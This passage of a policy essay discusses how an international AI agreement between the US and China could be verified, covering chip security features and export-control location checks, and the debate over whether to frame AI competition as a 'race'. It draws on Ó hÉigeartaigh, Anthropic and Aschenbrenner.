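The methods for verifying an international AI agreement are not ready to use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identified six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. It concluded that governments could eventually combine these to check compliance, but warned that some of the technology did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to defeat it.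 Researchers have tested methods for checking training on small language models, but cheating in those tests would not have endangered any country's security. The scientists who met at Geneva in 1958 had records from a real underground nuclear explosion, though only from one.

Inspections would also expose secrets. The Soviet Union treated inspectors as spies, and AI companies in both countries would worry about losing their best methods. Baker and colleagues therefore look for ways to confirm that a company followed the rules without showing inspectors its models.

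Security officials have shown more interest in the tools for verifying a treaty than in the treaty itself. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, who later asked for an investigation of the campaign against data centers, introduced a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. He wanted to catch smugglers, but the same checks could one day help verify a treaty, so some of the technology a treaty needs may get built to enforce export controls.

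### Refusing to call it a race

Some researchers think the other answers concede too much. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has criticized talk of an AI race since at least 2018, when he and the philosopher Stephen Cave wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that such talk is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes caution look like weakness and rivals look like enemies. They also warned that an actual race would tempt competitors to cut corners, and that winning it could give one group far too much power.

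In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing toward superintelligence in the way Americans described, and that the claim could become self-fulfilling. If Washington announces that it must dominate AI and cuts off China's chips, Beijing has good reason to treat AI as a struggle for survival. American hawks can then cite Beijing's response as proof that they were right.

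Anthropic partly agrees. Its May paper says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and warns that "neck-and-neck" competition would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic's solution is a larger American lead, which it thinks would also make Beijing more willing to discuss safety.

That last point is doubtful. A country two years behind might welcome limits on the leader, but it would hardly want an agreement that kept it two years behind. China's foreign ministry made this complaint about Amodei's slowdown in September. But Beijing might also see no reason to bargain if it expected to catch up soon, so a small lead doesn't guarantee cooperation.

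Hawks reply that China was competing long before anyone in Washington gave it a reason to. In 2017 its government published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and the founder of DeepSeek has said that his goal is human-level AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the Chinese government would make an all-out effort once it understood what superintelligence could do, whatever Americans called the competition. He also thought a comfortable lead would give the United States time to get safety right.

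The hawks are right that changing the vocabulary wouldn't stop Chinese companies from building better models. But the 2017 plan shows only that China wants a leading AI industry, as many governments do, not that it would gamble on superintelligence before anyone can control it. The export controls probably matter more to Beijing than the rhetoric, which is awkward for advocates who support the controls and also hope for an agreement.

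Of the four answers, Ó hÉigeartaigh's has the least visible support from American security officials. Anyone who says there needn't be a race still has to explain what the United States should do if China races anyway, and security officials will ask that first because their job is to prepare for the worst.
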